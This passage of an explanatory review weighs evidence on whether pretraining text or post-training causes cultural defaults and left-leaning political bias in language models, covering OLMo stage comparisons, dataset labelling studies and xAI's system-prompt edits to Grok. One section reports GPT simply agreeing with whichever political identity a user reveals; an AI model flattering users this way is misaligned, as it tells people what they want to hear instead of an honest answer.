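| Llama 3.1 8B | 109 → 174 | 0.78 → 0.66 | 164 → 407 | 144 → 391 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 117 → 174 | 0.79 → 0.65 | 237 → 417 | 194 → 333 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95 → 136 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 124 → 269 | 317 → 217 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80 → 154 | 0.77 → 0.73 | 100 → 250 | 202 → 285 |
| Mistral 7B | 91 → 160 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 98 → 233 | 146 → 580 |
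| Qwen2.5 7B | 147 → 150 | 0.71 → 0.62 | 98 → 321 | 385 → 304 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 142 → 118 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 183 → 489 | 399 → 247 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 144 → 127 | 0.66 → 0.60 | 180 → 343 | 606 → 386 |

Six of the eight models named more countries after tuning, but most of them also concentrated their mentions more heavily on a few. Mistral, the clearest example, went from naming 91 countries to 160, while its mentions of the United States roughly quadrupled. Counting countries alone would have made the tuned model look more diverse.

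The paper reports that entropy fell in every model, but in Gemma 2 9B it rose slightly, from 0.70 to 0.71. The measure may also exaggerate the change in Gemma 2 27B, because it divides entropy by ln n. If n is the number of countries each model named, as the paper's description suggests, naming more countries lowers the result for the same entropy. Without that division, Gemma 2 27B's answers were spread as widely as if it had named 29 countries equally often before tuning and 40 after. The same calculation shows that the answers of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models did narrow.

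Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also conclude that tuning moved every model family towards both Japan and the United States. Their figures support this only for Japan. Mentions of the United States fell in four of the eight models, including all three versions of Qwen. Base models failed to give a usable answer an average of 243 times out of 1,320, compared with 13 for tuned models, so a country's count could rise simply because tuned models gave more usable answers. Among mentions of the 12 countries tabulated in the paper, the American share rose only from 31% to 33%, while Japan's rose from 15% to 33%.

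Alibaba's Qwen models also moved towards China. The smallest one mentioned China 32 times before tuning and 310 times after, while Llama 3.1 8B's mentions fell from 85 to 25. Tuning therefore doesn't push every model towards the same countries. The Qwen models may have moved towards China because Alibaba's tuning examples contain more about it, though the study did not look at them.

Because base models don't reliably answer questions, the researchers gave them a longer prompt with four sample questions and answers. Two of the answers chose a country, and the researchers discarded any response that only repeated one of those countries. This removes copied answers, but also some that the model might have given without the examples.

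To see how much the prompt mattered, the researchers gave the base models' prompt to three tuned models from another family, OLMo. Japan and the United States still came up often, so the difference in prompts is probably not the main explanation. But they did not repeat this check with the eight models in the table or in any language other than English.

### The stage at which answers narrow

The Allen Institute for AI released versions of its OLMo models from several stages of training, so Fernandez de Landa and colleagues could test each model after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after the rest of post-training. Because the base models differed in how many usable answers they gave, the table shows mentions per 100 usable answers, calculated from the paper's counts.

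| Model and stage | Usable answers | Japan, per 100 | United States, per 100 | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 712 | 5 | 26 | 0.74 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 1,235 | 32 | 17 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3 7B, final | 1,279 | 37 | 13 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 1,211 | 5 | 8 | 0.84 |
| OLMo 2 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 1,068 | 12 | 49 | 0.63 |
| OLMo 2 7B, final | 1,267 | 13 | 45 | 0.64 |
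| OLMo 2 32B, base | 1,165 | 5 | 19 | 0.77 |
| OLMo 2 32B, after supervised fine-tuning | 1,287 | 28 | 30 | 0.65 |
| OLMo 2 32B, final | 1,276 | 17 | 29 | 0.71 |

In all three models, the largest change came with supervised fine-tuning. Later training changed little in the two smaller models and partly reversed the effect in the largest model.

In the base version of Olmo 3 7B, the United States appeared in answers five times as often as Japan. After supervised fine-tuning, Japan appeared almost twice as often as the United States. The tuning examples probably changed the order, rather than only exaggerating preferences from pretraining as a low temperature does. On any one question, a low temperature can't move a less likely answer ahead of a more likely one. Exaggeration could therefore produce this reversal only if Japan had been narrowly the most likely answer to many questions while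 the United States was far ahead on a few.

The two smaller models also shifted towards different countries, Olmo 3 towards Japan and OLMo 2 towards the United States. Post-training therefore doesn't shift every model towards the same country. The direction seems to depend on the examples used, the base model, or both.

*Value Drifts* (2025), by Mehar Bhatia and colleagues, followed models' stances through post-training and also found that supervised fine-tuning had the most effect. Fine-tuning moved the models towards the mix of values in its examples, and this mix mostly lasted through later training. Preference tuning on widely used data changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. When Bhatia and colleagues created pairs of answers with clearly different values, preference tuning could override what the models had learned earlier.

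Human raters can only choose between the answers they see, which is relevant to the common suggestion that they cause the bias. If both answers to a question about weddings describe a wedding in Kyoto, choosing either one will not teach the model to describe a wedding in Lagos.

### How much culture the tuning examples contain

If supervised fine-tuning changes a model's defaults, the content of the examples matters. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) tagged 5.6 million samples from public datasets that developers use at different stages of training. They used a model from Cohere, their employer, to label each sample's subject, any country it depended on, and whether it had cultural content, such as local food, social norms or stereotypes.

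| Stage | Dataset | Samples with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Dolci | 12.1% |
| Preference tuning | UltraFeedback | 17.9% |
| Training in step-by-step reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

*The Culture Funnel*, Cohere's August 2026 summary of the research, argues that cultural diversity narrows as models move from pretraining to post-training. Cultural content is much rarer in these post-training datasets than in the pretraining data. The decline isn't steady, though, because the preference data has a higher share of cultural content than the fine-tuning data. It also isn't inevitable, since 68% of the prompts had cultural content in the Aya dataset, for which volunteers from many countries wrote tuning examples.

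Much of the difference between the two datasets comes from the subjects they cover. Mathematics makes up 42% of the Dolci prompts and almost none of CulturaX. If Dolci prompts were cultural as often as CulturaX documents on the same subjects, 35% of them would be cultural. On this calculation, the choice of subjects accounts for the fall from 65% to 35%, and the further fall to 12% happens within subjects. In the humanities, for example, the share drops from 88% to 49%.

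Some of that remaining fall may be an artefact of how Sahu and colleagues tagged the data. They tagged whole documents in the pretraining data but only the prompts in the post-training data, assuming that an adequate answer to a cultural prompt will also be cultural. A long web page is more likely than a one-line prompt to mention a festival or a local dish. A prompt such as "Describe a wedding" may also have no cultural content even though its example answer is full of American customs. This method would miss such answers, which could teach a model to treat those customs as the default.

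The tags are rough. Human annotators who sorted prompts into kinds of cultural content had a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.24 and 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between the model and the majority of annotators ranged from 0.11 to 0.61. Tagging errors can't easily explain a fall as large as the one from 65% to 12%, but they make the smaller differences between post-training datasets less certain.

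Dolci is the dataset that Olmo 3's developers made for supervised fine-tuning. In the study, India is the most common country in Dolci's cultural prompts, as it is in CulturaX. But Olmo 3 7B's mentions of India rose only from 6 to 8 per 100 usable answers, while its mentions of Japan rose from 5 to 32. The countries in the prompts therefore don't explain the model's new default. Counting the countries in Dolci's example answers would be a better test of whether the tuning data does.

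The funnel's effect on a model is also unclear. Cohere warns that models may lose cultural understanding as they become better at abstract problems, but a model can learn algebra without forgetting what it knows about Ghanaian weddings. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much cultural knowledge models forget during post-training.

### Tuning with the same text but different labels

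Sahu and colleagues ran two experiments on tuning. In one, they took Tiny Aya Global, a finished assistant with 3.35 billion parameters, and tuned it further on only the cultural part of a multilingual version of Dolci. Its score on NormAd, a test of judging whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country, rose by only 0.2 percentage points. Its score on BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge such as popular foods and games, fell by 0.8 points, and its mathematics score fell by 5 points.

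In the other experiment, they tuned the base version of Tiny Aya on the full dataset twice, once with and once without labels for each example's subject, country and type of cultural content. The labels raised the NormAd score from 65.4% to 73.4% but lowered the BLEnD score by a point. Since the examples were otherwise the same, the labels probably helped the model apply what it already knew rather than adding facts.

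The improvement on NormAd depended on the test setup. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, labels lowered the score from 68.6% to 64.7%. Each result comes from a single run.

Tuning did little to close gaps in knowledge between countries. On BLEnD's English questions, Tiny Aya Global correctly answered 63% of those about the United States and 23% of those about northern Nigeria. After the extra cultural tuning, the figures were 67% and 20%. These questions name the country, so the gap can't come from the model assuming a default country.

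### Whether models know more than they show

People who hold the post-training view assume that models have learned about cultures they seldom mention. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered orange, as an American might, but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. The model had learned the Japanese fact but did not use it when the language was the only hint that the question was about Japan.

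They call this the explicit–implicit localization gap and measured it with questions that had two possible answers, usually one American and one local. For example, a model might have to choose whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". For each language and model:

gap = share of local answers in English after "I live in [country]" − share of local answers in the country's language without that sentence

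They tested seven models in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, with an American comparison in English. The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 points for Aya 8B in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap fell from 35 points for Gemma 2 9B to 22 for Gemma 2 27B, and from 37 for Llama 3.1 8B to 20 for Llama 3.1 70B. Adding one word from the culture to the prompt, such as a local dish or currency, made the gap much smaller.

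A model that answers correctly once the prompt names the country must have had some of the relevant knowledge. But the questions require little knowledge. When the prompt says "I live in Russia", for example, the model only has to recognize Sergey as a more Russian name than George. The measure also compares prompts that differ both in language and in whether they mention the country, so a model that is poor at Bengali could have a large gap without any preference for American answers.

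Results for English also make an American default less clear. Gemma 2 9B chose the American answer to English questions only 60% of the time, when random choice would give 50%. Adding "I live in the United States" raised this to 90%. In Turkish, it chose the Turkish answer 56% of the time without a country and 91% with one. In every language, Gemma seems to have made poor use of the question's language as a weak hint about the country, more than it defaulted to American answers on these questions. Some questions have no right answer without a country, which may be why GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of the questions about cities when it had no context.

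Veselovsky and colleagues also studied how Gemma 2 9B processes prompts internally. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes on a long list of numbers. They copied these numbers from a prompt that mentioned the user's country into a prompt that didn't, one layer at a time. Copying from layers 23 to 30 often changed the answer to the local one. Copying from the same layers had a weaker effect when the language of the prompt was the only hint. This suggests that both kinds of prompt activate the same knowledge, and that naming the country does so more strongly.

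Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) used a related method, CultureScope, in *Entangled in Representations* to find what else a model associates with its answer. They asked three tuned models questions about daily life in particular countries, such as where Greeks like to go on holiday. They then inserted the model's internal representation of the answer into a second prompt and had the same model list related concepts. For the question about Greece, the list might include Crete, Athens and the Aegean.

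Adding these concepts to the original question improved the answers. Accuracy on BLEnD rose from 48.5% to 54.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 46.3% to 50.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 46.8% to 49.3% for Aya Expanse 8B. Reminding the models which country the question was about did not have this effect. Because the concepts came from the models themselves, this is good evidence that some wrong answers come from the models failing to use knowledge they already have.

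But the method found few distinctive concepts that the models associated with Assam, Azerbaijan and Ethiopia. The models were also less accurate on questions about places whose main language has little available text. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models may need more training data about these cultures, because reducing bias won't give a model knowledge it lacks.

They also report that the models have a Western bias internally, but the evidence for this is weaker. One of their tests offered wrong answers taken from other cultures and measured which ones the models chose. Llama chose the option from a culture with a lot of text in 19% of cases, and each of the other wrong options in 18%. For Qwen the figures were 20% and 16%. The group with a lot of text also included Algeria, China, Iran and Mexico, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a preference for the West.

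These findings don't show whether the gap between what models know and what they answer arose before or during post-training, because all three of Yu and colleagues' models, as well as Gemma, had already gone through it. The frequency mechanism would also produce such a gap in a base model, because naming a country in the prompt can outweigh a common default. The findings do rule out the idea that models favour a few countries only because they know nothing about the rest.

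### Weighing the two explanations

The evidence is clearest when what a model knows is considered separately from what it says by default. Pretraining text explains much of what models know. When Mukherjee and colleagues changed only the pretraining news, the models' predictions changed, while extra tuning of Tiny Aya left a gap of more than 40 points between the United States and northern Nigeria. Post-training is the better-supported explanation for defaults. In all three OLMo models, answers became much more concentrated at one stage of tuning, and in Olmo 3 7B the most common country also changed. No experiment on pretraining text has yet shown a comparable change in a model's default country.

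Base models also have cultural preferences. The base version of Qwen2.5 72B mentioned the United States 606 times in answer to 1,320 questions, and Dunn and colleagues found that two other families of base models predicted American and British tweets best. Post-training can strengthen such a preference, weaken it or replace it with another. It weakened the preference for the United States in the Qwen models and replaced it with one for Japan in Olmo 3 7B. Mor-Lan and colleagues found more American answers to factual questions after tuning in every model family they tested, though the tuned models also gave longer lists of answers.

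The best evidence against post-training being the main cause of cultural bias comes from research on cognitive bias. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and tuned each on its own examples and on the other's, which they call cross-tuning. Models should share biases with others tuned on the same examples if the examples cause the biases, and with others built on the same base if pretraining does.

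The base model mattered more than the tuning examples. Grouping the models by base scored 0.10 on a measure of how distinct the groups are, where 0 means they overlap and 1 means they are clearly separate. Grouping them by tuning examples scored 0.03. Both scores are low, so neither grouping explains the biases well. Itzhak and colleagues tuned the models by training only a small set of added parameters, which might limit how far a model can move from its base. However, they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully tuned.

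This result may not apply to the countries that models choose by default. A preference for the 90% survival rate probably reflects habits of reasoning found in many kinds of text, whereas a few thousand examples about Kyoto could be enough to make Japan a model's usual choice. The result still shows that tuning doesn't simply overwrite what a model learned earlier, and that comparing a base model with its tuned version can overstate the effect of tuning.

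The disagreement is also partly about which data counts. Tuning examples are training text too, so people who blame them for cultural bias still believe that each culture's share of the data matters, but they think a small dataset used late in training can matter more than a huge one used earlier. The over-representation ratio can be calculated for either dataset. If a tenth of the example answers about culture described Japan, which has about 1.5% of the world's people, Japan's ratio in those answers would be nearly 7, whatever its share of the web.

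The two datasets aren't fully separate either. Models wrote some of the examples in Dolci, and UltraFeedback relies on ratings by AI. Suppose an older model learned from web text to describe Japanese tea ceremonies whenever someone asks about tradition, and a developer uses its answers as tuning examples. The new model acquires this default in post-training, but the default came from the older model's pretraining.

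In another version of the post-training view, the narrowing comes from teaching a model to give one good answer where a base model would produce many different continuations. This alone could limit its answers to a few safe choices, even if the training examples were perfectly balanced across cultures or had no cultural content. The narrowing in most tuned models fits this explanation, but the move from the United States to Japan in Olmo 3 7B is harder to explain without considering the content of the examples.

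### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could settle much of this by applying cross-tuning to default countries while also controlling the pretraining text. They would start with the two base models that would test the pretraining view, one pretrained on text that is 40% American and the other on text that is 10% American. They would tune one copy of each on mostly American answers, a second on answers spread evenly over many countries, and a third on only mathematics and code. They would then ask all six tuned models the CROQ questions, with and without naming a country.

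| Result when the question names no country | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| American answers follow the pretraining text, whatever the tuning examples | Shares in the pretraining text |
| American answers follow the tuning examples, whatever the pretraining text | Shares in the tuning examples |
| Answers narrow to a few countries even after tuning on mathematics and code | The process of tuning itself |
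| American examples have a large effect only on the model with more American pretraining text | A combination of the two datasets |

The questions that name a country would show whether a model had stopped mentioning a culture or had never learned about it. Researchers would also have to train each version several times, because chance affects the results of tuning. Itzhak and colleagues used three random starting points for each combination. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeats each of its five ways of tuning with two extra random starting points. The OLMo comparison has only one version of each model at each stage.

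Training new base models is expensive, but researchers could run a cheaper test on existing ones. OLMo 2 7B came to favour the United States after supervised fine-tuning, and Olmo 3 7B came to favour Japan. Researchers could fine-tune each base model on the other's examples and ask the CROQ questions again. If OLMo 2 then favoured Japan and Olmo 3 favoured the United States, the fine-tuning examples would be the main cause of the difference between them. If each model still favoured the same country as before, the cause would lie in the base models.

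## Where left–right political bias comes from

People on opposite sides of a political dispute often live in the same country and write in the same language, so comparing a model's answers with those of whole countries will not show which side it favours. Studies that test for political bias directly usually find that chatbots lean left. Some researchers attribute the lean to the text that models learn from, and others to the companies that build them. A few suspect that the tests produce much of it.

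### How to measure a political lean

Many studies use the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The only possible answers are "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree". A weighted sum of the answers gives a position on two axes, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites a study in which 25 of 26 models landed in the left-libertarian quadrant.

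Other tests use real political decisions. Some use statements from voting advice applications, which help people find the party closest to their views. These statements concern specific policies, such as free childcare for at least three days a week. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, 2026) compares the votes that models predict with how members of parliaments voted. The choice of questions can change the result. Timoneda cites a study in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 Swiss referendums.

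Developers tend to test for political bias with paired requests, like the speeches for and against a tax increase described earlier. Anthropic asks its models to argue for opposing positions, and OpenAI writes each of about 500 prompts in five versions with different slants. These tests measure even-handedness, or whether a model treats opposed political requests with equal willingness, quality and care.

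Researchers can also ask users how slanted an answer seems, as in a Stanford working paper on "perceived slant" that *PoliticsBench* (2026) cites. These ratings can capture slant in tone or choice of facts, which agree-or-disagree questions miss. But they depend on the raters' own politics, because a sentence that seems neutral to one person may seem partisan to another.

### When a model has to choose

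The main objection to questionnaires is that they force models to take sides. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that 10 of the 12 earlier studies using the Political Compass Test had told models to pick one of its four options. They gave the test to ten models without that instruction. Four never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave invalid answers to about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 included arguments for both sides.

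Forcing the choice did not produce stable answers either. Röttger and colleagues tried ten wordings of the opening question, such as asking for the model's "view" or its "thoughts". GPT-3.5's answers switched between agreement and disagreement depending on the wording for 23 of the 62 propositions, including the one that sex outside marriage is usually immoral. Its overall position moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), a greater distance than separated Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020.

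Yet GPT-3.5 and the other model in this experiment stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings. The instability therefore casts more doubt on how far left a model is than on whether it is left of centre. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test on similar grounds, citing earlier work by David Rozado that found a lean in the same direction on different questionnaires. But Rozado accepts in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) that forced choices don't reflect how people normally use chatbots.

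The questionnaire format could still produce a consistent political lean. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B freely continue 84 unfinished sentences, many of them about politics. The tuned version completed the political ones with balanced lists of arguments or neutral descriptions. Tam suggests that such a model leans left on questionnaires only because they require it to take a position, and its answers happen to match positions that the tests count as progressive.

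This is plausible for some models, but it does not make the lean harmless. People ask chatbots for straight answers, and a list with three arguments on each side can still give one side stronger arguments. Tam also studied only one small model from 2024.

Researchers have designed several tests to address this objection. Some repeat each question in dozens of wordings. Others infer a model's opinions from how it describes people or writes essays, rather than asking for them. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) puts example answers in the prompt so that the test also works on base models.

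Open-ended tests have weaknesses too, because their results can depend on how the prompts are made. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compared template-based prompts with prompts written by a language model. Both GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 leaned more strongly towards urgent action on climate change when neutral prompts on the topic came from templates.

A model's political lean can also vary with the user. In 7,500 conversations with six assistants, Timoneda randomly assigned political identities to simulated users, who revealed them in small talk before asking a question. On abortion, GPT agreed with whoever was asking, Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone, and Grok moved towards conservative users but not liberal ones. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never with others. An average over all users would hide these differences,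 and GPT could appear perfectly centrist because its agreement with liberal and conservative users would cancel out.

### The political content of training text

If the lean comes from the training text, that text should lean too. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues tested this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026). They chose three families of open models, Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, because their training corpora do not overlap. They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, excluding collections of code and mathematics. Two language models then labelled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

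| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci, fine-tuning examples | Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
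| Dolci, preference pairs | Preference tuning of Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The post-training datasets contain less political text than the pretraining ones, but their political text is much more one-sided. Relative to an even split between left and right, the over-representation ratio of left-leaning text is about 1.3 in Dolma 3 (64% ÷ 50%) and 1.7 in the fine-tuning examples (86% ÷ 50%). An even split is only one possible reference, and Ceron and colleagues do not argue that developers should aim for it.

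The labels contain errors. On a test set of American news articles, the two models together found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and labelled many of the rest neutral. Their left and right labels were correct about four times out of five. The real skew could therefore be larger than the table shows.

Other errors could have exaggerated it. More than 93% of the documents in every dataset are neutral, but neither of the study's test sets for these labels included neutral pages from outside the news. If the labelling models wrongly marked 1% of the neutral documents in Dolma 3 as left-leaning, those errors would make up about a quarter of its left-leaning total. The models' instructions also gave "estate tax" as an example of left-leaning language and "death tax" as the right-leaning equivalent, although "estate tax" is the official name in American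 law. The models may therefore have labelled ordinary official wording as left-leaning.

Ceron and colleagues checked the skew by looking at which news outlets the documents came from. Of the documents they could match to a list of outlets, between 80% and 86% came from left-leaning ones. But 74 of the 94 outlets on the list (79%) count as left-leaning, so a corpus with the same number of pages from each outlet would give nearly the same result. They also checked only documents that the labelling models had already marked as left or right. The check therefore adds little independent evidence about how each corpus was put together, although its result is consistent with the most visited American news sites publishing more left-leaning articles.

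### What a correlation of 0.88 can show

The second half of the study compares the text with the models' answers. Ceron and colleagues took 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries and sorted them into eight policy issues, such as welfare and migration. They put each statement in six forms, including a negated one, and combined these with 12 instructions. They collected 30 answers to each of the 72 combinations, or 2,160 answers per statement. This deals with the problem of wording far better than running a questionnaire once.

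For the text, they had GPT-5.4 mini label whether documents supported or opposed each policy:

stance of a dataset = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

RefinedWeb, for instance, had 839 documents in favour of more environmental protection and 217 against, which gives a score of (839 − 217) ÷ 1,056 = 0.59. The models' answers have a similar scale, also from −1 to 1.

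The correlation between the stances in the text and the models' answers averaged 0.88 across seven pairs of model and dataset, five of which involve Olmo 3. It was between 0.91 and 0.96 for the Olmo 3 models and 0.88 for Falcon2. For Pythia it was 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave so many invalid answers.

Each correlation rests on only eight points, one per issue, and the labels are imperfect. In a test on 200 documents, when GPT-5.4 mini said that a text took a particular stance on a policy, it was right about 78% of the time, but only 69% of the time for law and order. Two human annotators agreed fairly well on environmental protection and much less on government spending.

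The correlation is less informative than it looks because of how the issues are worded. Supporting the policy is the left-wing position on four issues, such as expanding the welfare state, and the right-wing position on the other four, such as restricting migration. A dataset and a model that both lean left will therefore tend to score positive on the first four and negative on the rest, which is enough to produce a high correlation.

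The paper's counts for RefinedWeb show how large this effect is. If a model leaned left by the same amount on every issue, whatever its training text contained, its stances would have a correlation of 0.91 with those in RefinedWeb, slightly higher than Falcon2's. The paper's result therefore supports the claim that the texts and the models both lean left, but it hardly tests whether models lean further left on the issues where their text does. Scoring every issue so that a positive number meant a left-wing stance would test this better.

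The correlation also can't show that each model learned its views from its own corpus. The stances in the four pretraining corpora are so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that Falcon2 would probably match Pythia's corpus about as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that their results do not establish a cause. They studied only English text and answers, so the skew may differ in other languages.

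In a comparison across training stages, the base version of Olmo 3 already leaned the same way as the tuned versions, though its answers were less consistent and showed no clear stance on two issues. Fine-tuning mostly strengthened the lean. This suggests that pretraining text gave the model its initial lean and that the tuning examples, which were more one-sided, reinforced it, but only one model family had data available for every stage.

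### The view that models reflect their developers

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, put more weight on who builds a model. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures in up to six languages, using prompts that resembled ordinary use, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, the same model read each description and rated how its writer probably felt about the person, from "very negative" to "very positive".

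American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more positive than Grok about people associated with equality, minority rights and environmentalism, while Grok was more positive about people associated with national sovereignty and central authority.

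Some of these results fit the paper's title better than others. Differences between the texts in each language could explain why the same model gave different assessments in different languages, but its developer's ideology does not easily explain this. The gap between Gemini and Grok suggests that the companies had an influence, since both models presumably learned from much of the same English web. But the models from OpenAI and Anthropic were similar to Grok, and Meta's were similar to Gemini. These groups don't obviously match the politics of the companies' leaders.

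Each model judged its own text, so the method also can't distinguish whether models described people differently or just rated similar descriptions differently. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes. They point out that a company's influence can include its choice of training text, so their explanation partly overlaps with the one based on data.

Comparing a model's base and tuned versions gives better evidence about the companies' role. Bladon and Bent (2026) did this for seven models in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, using disputes between governments rather than between left and right. In one scenario, a country shoots down another's military aircraft, and the model has to say which country acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no significant preference for or against China, but the tuned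 version favoured China at average odds of about 18 to 1.

Six of the seven models moved in the direction expected from their developer's home country, including the three Western ones, which became less favourable to China. This pattern is weaker than the result for Qwen alone, because a split at least as uneven as six to one would happen by chance one time in eight, and no other model ended up clearly on China's side. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have preferences that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal. Still, the change in Qwen is hard to explain without something in Alibaba's post-training.

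Post-training has less consistent effects on left–right questions. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* found small or moderate changes on most of its questions and a reversed lean in a few cases, such as two Llama models on stay-at-home parenting. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which uses politicians' social media posts, found that the share of neutral answers rose from base to tuned models, from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen.

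Tam's comparison shows why the political lean of a base model is hard to determine. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", but continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". It seems to have imitated whichever side usually writes such a sentence. The tuned version described both subjects neutrally. Tam also found a pattern in the tuned model's internal activity that separates the language of Republican politicians from that of Democrats. Tam concludes that tuning mostly stops the model from expressing partisan views without erasing what it has learned about them.

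### What xAI's changes did to Grok

The chatbot Grok is the clearest case of a developer changing a model's politics. Elon Musk, who owns its maker, xAI, has often complained that Grok's answers are too "woke". xAI made many of the changes in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Changing the prompt does not alter the trained model, so one can restore an old prompt and compare the answers.

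In 2025, the *New York Times* tested Grok under different system prompts, using 41 political questions written by a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes one question, which asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the system prompt from May, Grok did not pick either side. In July, after xAI had told it to be "politically incorrect", it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

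By 11 July, the updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, mostly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly those about social issues such as abortion, according to a passage FlowingData (2025) quotes from the newspaper. A business version of Grok that ran without these instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

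The model stayed the same and only the instructions changed, so this is much stronger evidence of a cause than a comparison between companies. It also shows that instructions are an imprecise way to steer a model. In the same month, Grok praised Adolf Hitler while instructed to be politically incorrect, and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction.

Other changes concerned particular people or topics. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that an update in February 2025 briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee for the change. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts that in July, Musk objected to an answer that named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Grok then began to name low fertility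 rates, one of Musk's concerns, instead.

A slant can also come from the web pages a chatbot looks up. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races, and told them to name one candidate. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok's search results included posts on the social network X in 41% of answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%.

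Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it had no web access. Its picks therefore seem to depend heavily on what it finds online, although the model also generates the search queries. The prompt ruled out a balanced answer, so the figures of 92% and 97% exaggerate how partisan the models are in ordinary use. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

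### A political lean that nobody chose

Musk's complaints are also evidence that a model's politics don't always come from its owner. Musk wanted a chatbot less liberal than its rivals, but he had to keep asking for corrections. xAI probably didn't choose the original lean, and text from the web is one likely source of it.

Over-representation could produce such a lean without any political decision. Suppose that 64% of the documents that take a side on some question take the left-wing side, about the same share as in Dolma 3 as a whole, and that a model learns this proportion accurately. A low temperature then enlarges the majority, as it does with default countries. At a temperature of 0.5, the model would take the left-wing side 76% of the time. Governments can also deliberately increase their share of the text by scripting news.

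Post-training can also add to the lean unintentionally. Some of Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples come from other models and may carry over a slant from them. In one common topic among the political examples, the most typical words include "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful". Some of the examples in this topic may be meant to teach a model to refuse offensive requests, and the labelling models may have labelled those refusals as progressive.

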